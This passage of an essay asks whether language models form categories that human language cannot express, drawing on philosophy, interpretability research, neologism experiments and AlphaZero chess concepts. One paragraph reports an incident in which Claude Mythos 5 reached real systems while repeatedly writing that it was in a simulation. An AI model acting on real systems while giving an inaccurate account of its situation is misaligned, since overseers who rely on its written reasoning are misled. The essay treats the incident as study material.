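For similar reasons, the 60–80% isn't the share of an activation that people now understand. The NLA that started from false statements scored 0.68, yet its descriptions would badly misinform a reader. Even a true description might tell a person less than it gives the reconstructor, which is built from the target model's layers. Suppose the target model sorts recipes by a distinction that people don't draw, and the verbalizer quotes part of a recipe. The reconstructor could apply the same distinction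 to the quoted words and rebuild that part of the activation correctly. A person could read the same quotation without noticing the distinction, and that part of the activation would still count toward the score.

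## Whether some categories cannot be expressed in human language

Natural language autoencoders fail to recover part of a model's state, but a longer description or a better reader might make it possible to express that part in English. The claim that a category can't be expressed in human language at all is much stronger, and it has at least four versions of differing strength.

| Grade | What a person would need to learn the category | Everyday comparison |
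|---|---|---|
| No single word | A phrase | *Goluboy*, for an English speaker |
| Very long description | Pages of conditions | Who counts as a resident for tax |
| Learnable only from examples | Practice on many cases | A friend's handwriting |
| Beyond human grasp | Nothing would be enough | None that everyone would accept |

Learning a category here means becoming able to sort new cases without using the model. Anyone with access to the activations can already sort cases into any category the model uses by running the model and checking whether the corresponding pattern is active. The last row has no agreed example because anyone who offered one would have to say what the category was.

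The sceptic ends by suggesting that a transformer's categories may not fit human language at all. If a category has no word or takes a long description, that doesn't show that language can't express it, since people coin words and write long descriptions all the time.

### Alien content

Cappelen and Dever use "alien content" to mean content that people do not or cannot express, so the term covers several of these grades. In one of their examples, people in a community are dying younger than before and nobody can work out why. Researchers give an AI system an enormous amount of data, including medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and GPS traces. The system settles on a crucial factor and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system.

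The factor might be a known parasite, or an undetected disease that only lacks a name. It might also be a cause that doesn't fit categories such as "disease" and "violence", so people wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for. Even then, the system would be sorting things by whether they have the factor, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn to do the same from examples. If that failed, people could look for the closest category of their own.

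Their other example is a map-making system that is free to redesign its methods. It moves to projections that people find less and less natural, adopts a non-Euclidean geometry, mixes spatial relations with temporal and political ones, and uses symbols whose meanings depend on each other. Eventually people might not be able to understand its maps at all, but the example is imaginary. Cappelen and Dever also describe each change in English, so perhaps a cartographer could learn to read the maps with enough time.

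They propose two remedies for content that people can't translate. One is *bridging*, which means finding human content that corresponds to the alien content without matching it exactly. For example, two people rarely associate exactly the same ideas with a name, but their ideas are similar enough for them to communicate using it. Similarly, a description of a painting captures only part of what the painting shows. The English descriptions that recover part of an activation may be partial bridges like this.

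People can sometimes understand one kind of content through another that has a similar use. "Ouch" expresses pain and is neither true nor false, while "I am in pain" reports it. Someone whose language had only reports could still make good sense of "ouch" by treating it as a report. To understand an AI system's content this way, people would need to know what that content does for the system, but philosophers have mostly described what content does for people.

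*Integration* means that people adopt the alien category themselves. Suppose a diagnostic system sorts patients in a new way and flashes a red light for some of them. Doctors could define a new word, "gloobish", as "has whatever feature makes the light flash". They could use the word immediately but would have learned almost nothing. Cappelen and Dever compare this to inventing a word that means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means, without knowing any Greek.

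People who use the word "gloobish" for an AI system's category would prefer it to mean the same as the system's own category. People manage this with each other by deferring to experts. In an example of Hilary Putnam's, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still means elms by "elm", because other people can tell them apart. But deferring may involve respecting an expert's knowledge, and it may not make sense to respect an AI system in that way. Even if deference worked, a word for the system's category could be in common use without anyone understanding the category, just as the person in Putnam's example uses "elm" without being able to recognise one.

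### Davidson's argument against untranslatable concepts

In his 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have reason to think that some activity is speech only if they can interpret it, which means working out what the speakers believe and mean.
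2. Interpreting speakers involves matching their sentences with sentences of one's own.
3. So any evidence that people can't translate an activity is also evidence that it isn't speech.

Cappelen and Dever give two replies to a follower of Quine and Davidson who says that translators can always apply their method and get a result. The first is that the method might produce no translation. People might recognise that a system is classifying objects intelligently and still find that none of their own categories divide the objects in the same way. The second is that AI systems may lack the beliefs and desires that the method relies on.

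Davidson's argument is more persuasive about a system whose categories are all foreign to humans than about a language model. Even Pierucci and colleagues expect a model's categories to overlap largely with human ones, so the open question is whether a few of them fall outside that overlap. Researchers can also intervene on a model's activations, which Davidson's interpreter can't do with a speaker. These interventions could give researchers a reason to believe a category exists before anyone could say what it was.

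In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund distinguishes three ways a language could be alien. It might have strange predicates like "grue". It might build its sentences from parts that are not names, predicates or any other familiar type. Or it might have no sentences that are true or false, only something that serves a similar function. He sets aside the strange predicates because they belong to a familiar logical type, even if they are too odd for people to learn in practice. His use of "alien" is therefore a poor guide to what people can grasp, since it excludes some categories that people might never learn and includes languages that they might learn easily.

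Eklund believes that languages with alien structure are possible. He asks "why not?" and rejects the specific arguments that they are impossible. He doesn't rely on any particular example because he thinks all the proposed ones may be open to challenge. Davidson claimed that nobody can understand how any sentence works without understanding predication, but Eklund thinks this claim rests only on familiar languages and that Davidson's 1974 essay doesn't support it.

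This is a reasonable default about what is possible, but it is weak evidence about current models. Eklund considers whether a model's English might have an alien underlying structure, because models learn language by general methods and people may rely on a specialised faculty. He finds this doubtful, since a general learner could also acquire English with its actual structure. He sees less reason to expect human structure in a language that an AI system developed itself.

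### The counting argument

Pierucci and colleagues call a distinction a *xeno-representation* if a model represents and uses it but no adequate human concept captures it. To show that such distinctions are possible, they compare the number of possible groupings of a model's internal states with the number of possible descriptions.

A description is a finite string of symbols, so someone could in principle put all descriptions in a numbered list, shortest first. If a model had infinitely many possible states, the list could not cover every grouping of those states. We can number some of the states and form a grouping that includes state 1 exactly when the grouping given by description 1 excludes it, includes state 2 exactly when the grouping given by description 2 excludes it, and so on. This new grouping differs from every grouping the list describes in at least one state, so no description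 picks it out. The paper uses Cantor's theorem, which rests on this reasoning.

Real models store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states. We can then define any grouping of those states by listing its members, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that the gap between a model's categories and human language becomes a matter of how long the descriptions are. A case with 20 units, each either on or off, shows how large that gap is.

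| What there is to count | Number |
|---|---|
| States of the 20 units | 2^20 = 1,048,576 |
| Groupings of those states | 2^1,048,576, or about 10^315,653 |
| Texts of up to 1,000 characters from a 100-character alphabet | about 10^2,000 |

Nearly all of the groupings therefore have no description of 1,000 characters or fewer. But every one of them can be described in about 158,000 characters, the length of a short book, by listing a yes or no for each state in turn, in a code that packs between six and seven answers into each character. So for 20 units the argument shows only that most groupings need a very long description. Nobody could write out such a list for a full activation of 65,536 bits, which has 2^65,536 possible states.

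This doesn't show that a model uses any of these groupings. The numbers are the same for 20 light switches, which don't use categories, and for 20 neurons that are each either firing or silent. If the numbers were evidence of inexpressible categories in transformers, they would be equally good evidence of them in brains.

Most of the groupings are also far too irregular for a model to use. Suppose the next step in the network is a single unit that multiplies each of the 20 values by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the 20 weights and the threshold are stored in 16 bits each, the unit has 2^336 possible settings, or about 10^101. That is far fewer than the 10^2,000 texts, and anyone could describe a setting in about 200 characters by listing its numbers. A whole model can draw many more distinctions than one unit, but its weights are also a finite list,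 and together with the model's design they specify everything it computes.

A list of weights wouldn't help anyone understand the category, though. Whether people can understand a description doesn't depend only on its length, so counting descriptions can't show which categories people are able to grasp, and Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that it can. They think most groupings are arbitrary cuts or noise, and that which ones trained models actually use is an empirical question.

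### Looking for a real case

Pierucci and colleagues propose three criteria for a candidate xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can reliably identify the same internal structure across a defined set of contexts.
2. Interventions show that the structure affects the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of what it represents, even though the structure itself is stable.

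Their September 2026 paper names no real case that meets these criteria and gives only hypothetical examples. One, the "echoid", is a pattern that makes distant words more likely to share some feature of spelling. The paper acknowledges that people could describe it completely, so it would lack only a name. Another hypothetical pattern responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Something overturned an expectation" is a fair first description. If the model's category were narrower than this description, people might still learn its boundaries from enough examples.

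Pierucci and colleagues also consider points between familiar concepts. Ambivalence and indifference lie between love and hate, but nobody has a concept halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Any two of a model's vectors, however, have a midpoint. If love were (2, 0) and the theorem were (0, 4), the midpoint would be (1, 2). Pierucci and colleagues agree that the mere existence of this point is uninteresting. It would matter only if the model used it, for example if pushing activations there had stable effects that neither concept could explain.

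They discuss a real incident in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached real systems. They use it to show that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour, and say that the incident isn't evidence of a xeno-representation.

The third criterion is the hardest to apply because it depends on the methods available at the time. Those methods could fail on a category that needs ten pages of description just as badly as on one that no human could grasp. Labels could also be unstable because the structure mixes several ordinary categories. A structure that met all three criteria would therefore be worth studying, but researchers would still have to find out which grade it belonged to. Pierucci and colleagues seem to accept this, since they hope for partial translation and eventual understanding,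 and don't want to declare such structures permanently unknowable.

### Strange formats with ordinary content

Some internal structures look very unlike anything in English but represent something familiar. For example, Engels and colleagues found language models that represent the days of the week in a circle.

Seven days evenly spaced around a circle would be about 51.4 degrees apart. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Friday is at about 205.7. To find the day four days after Friday, a model could add another 205.7 degrees to get 411.4, which is one full turn plus 51.4, so the answer is Tuesday. People don't usually work this out with angles, but the model is still representing the same days in an unfamiliar format, much as "XIV" and "14" are different formats for the same number.

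People rarely need to keep a running count of the characters in a line, as Claude does, but "46 characters since the last line break" expresses that count exactly, whatever shape it has in the activations. The weekdays fit none of the four grades, and the character count fits only the grade for categories that have a phrase but no single word.

Eklund similarly argues that a language can look alien even though its sentences have ordinary meanings. The sentence "Mortal senile wise" has only predicates, which seems to break the rules of any familiar grammar. But if by convention it means "something is mortal, senile and wise", its meaning is ordinary. Likewise, a sentence of two names could mean that both names refer to the same thing.

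The format of information can still affect what people are able to learn from it. A map of 500 towns contains the same information as a list of their 1,000 coordinates, but people would see at once on the map that the towns follow a river, while few could tell from the list. Some model categories that seem to need a very long description might become easy to learn in a better format, which need not be verbal.

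### New words for machine concepts

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to extend human language so that people and models can discuss a model's categories. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for machine concepts. Their argument is mainly practical, and they concede that a description may exist in English for any concept, although it might be long and cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "houseboat". A new word also helps researchers remember that what a model treats as positive sentiment, for example, may differ from what people mean by it.

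One method adds a new token to a model's vocabulary and gives it its own vector. Training changes only this vector, so that prompts containing the new token lead to one kind of answer rather than another.

Two of the three experiments taught Gemma, a Google model, new words for human concepts. One of the words stood for variety. Without it, Gemma mostly answered 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the new word to the prompt made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

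In the remaining experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to convey a machine concept to people. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word for the kind of answer it scored highly. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. When the request was for a tiramisu recipe, the good answer was effusive and the bad one was a refusal. The difference in scores is modest, and these two answers don't suggest a standard of quality that people couldn't recognise.

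Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then tested whether a model can explain such words. They taught Gemma-3-4B-IT seven new words for categories such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers. Training used only examples, never a description. They then asked the model what each word meant, put its explanation into the prompt in place of the word, and measured how far the answers moved from the model's usual behaviour towards the training examples:

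share of the gap closed = (x − usual) / (examples − usual)

An informal early experiment shows how the measure works. The researchers had trained a word for single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. Gemma's suggestions included "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 27.1 sentences of the 41.7-sentence gap, or 65%. The word also shortened answers from another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

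| Category | New word | Gemma's long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

On average, Gemma's long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, but its first synonyms usually didn't. One would expect this if a phrase or a paragraph could express the categories but a single word couldn't capture them well. But the researchers chose all seven categories, so the results don't show whether a model could explain a category that people didn't already have.

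Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it makes models give short answers, though people wouldn't consider it a word for brevity. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about both papers, adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone. So "lack" may describe what the model learned better than the researchers' own label does. This gives some support to the sceptic's view that a model can connect a familiar word with an unexpected category. But a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be missing, and "terse" describes the category well enough.

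The result for "like" is a reason to apply the third criterion for xeno-representations cautiously. Gemma's description of that word closed only 32% of the gap, even though the category takes five words to state in English: "uses the word 'like' often". A model's failure to describe a stable internal pattern is therefore weak evidence that the pattern is hard to describe. According to the blog post, nobody has yet worked out when models can explain what they have learned in this way.

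Hewitt and colleagues also trained a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns higher probability, a category with no obvious description. The word helped elicit such answers, whereas a few examples in the prompt didn't reliably do so. We can refer to this category in English, just as we can use "gloobish" to refer to whatever makes the red light flash, but that doesn't explain what the answers have in common.

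### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers have used the chess program AlphaZero to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) showed that many of its internal representations nevertheless correspond to human chess concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

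In "Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap", Schut et al. searched AlphaZero's activations for directions linked to its plans, without deciding in advance what the directions should mean. They kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and another AI system could learn the concept from examples. They then selected chess positions to illustrate each remaining concept.

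The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same positions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody gave them a verbal definition of the concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it. Each stage had 12 positions for three of the players and 16 for the fourth.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
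|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct moves out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. All four improved, but the fourth found only one more correct move. Schut and colleagues note that the positions may have varied in difficulty. There was also no comparison group that studied unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style of play.

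One grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves for a particular concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one practice position, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens the protection of Black's king, which allows White to sacrifice the queen later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn was clever. So although the grandmaster had learned from examples, at least part of the concept could also be described in words.

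Another grandmaster didn't learn a concept that involves gaining space while behind in material. The player had found AlphaZero's move in one position before the lesson but missed its move in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues think this concept may be inherently difficult or may take more than four examples to learn.

The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes what the researchers extracted as "machine-unique knowledge". Much of it seems to consist of familiar chess ideas, prioritized differently than human players would prioritize them. Of the concepts that people had labelled, space and recapturing pieces were the most strongly linked to the concept behind the bishop move. The researchers suggest that human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that make some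 plans seem unnatural to them, and that AlphaZero never learned these rules.

The study is good evidence that people can learn some categories from a machine that had no human examples to copy. It is much weaker evidence on whether there are categories people cannot grasp, because the researchers looked for concepts that could be taught. They tested whether a concept could be taught by teaching it to another AI system, and they note that teaching people may be inherently different, so a concept that no person could learn might still have passed the test.
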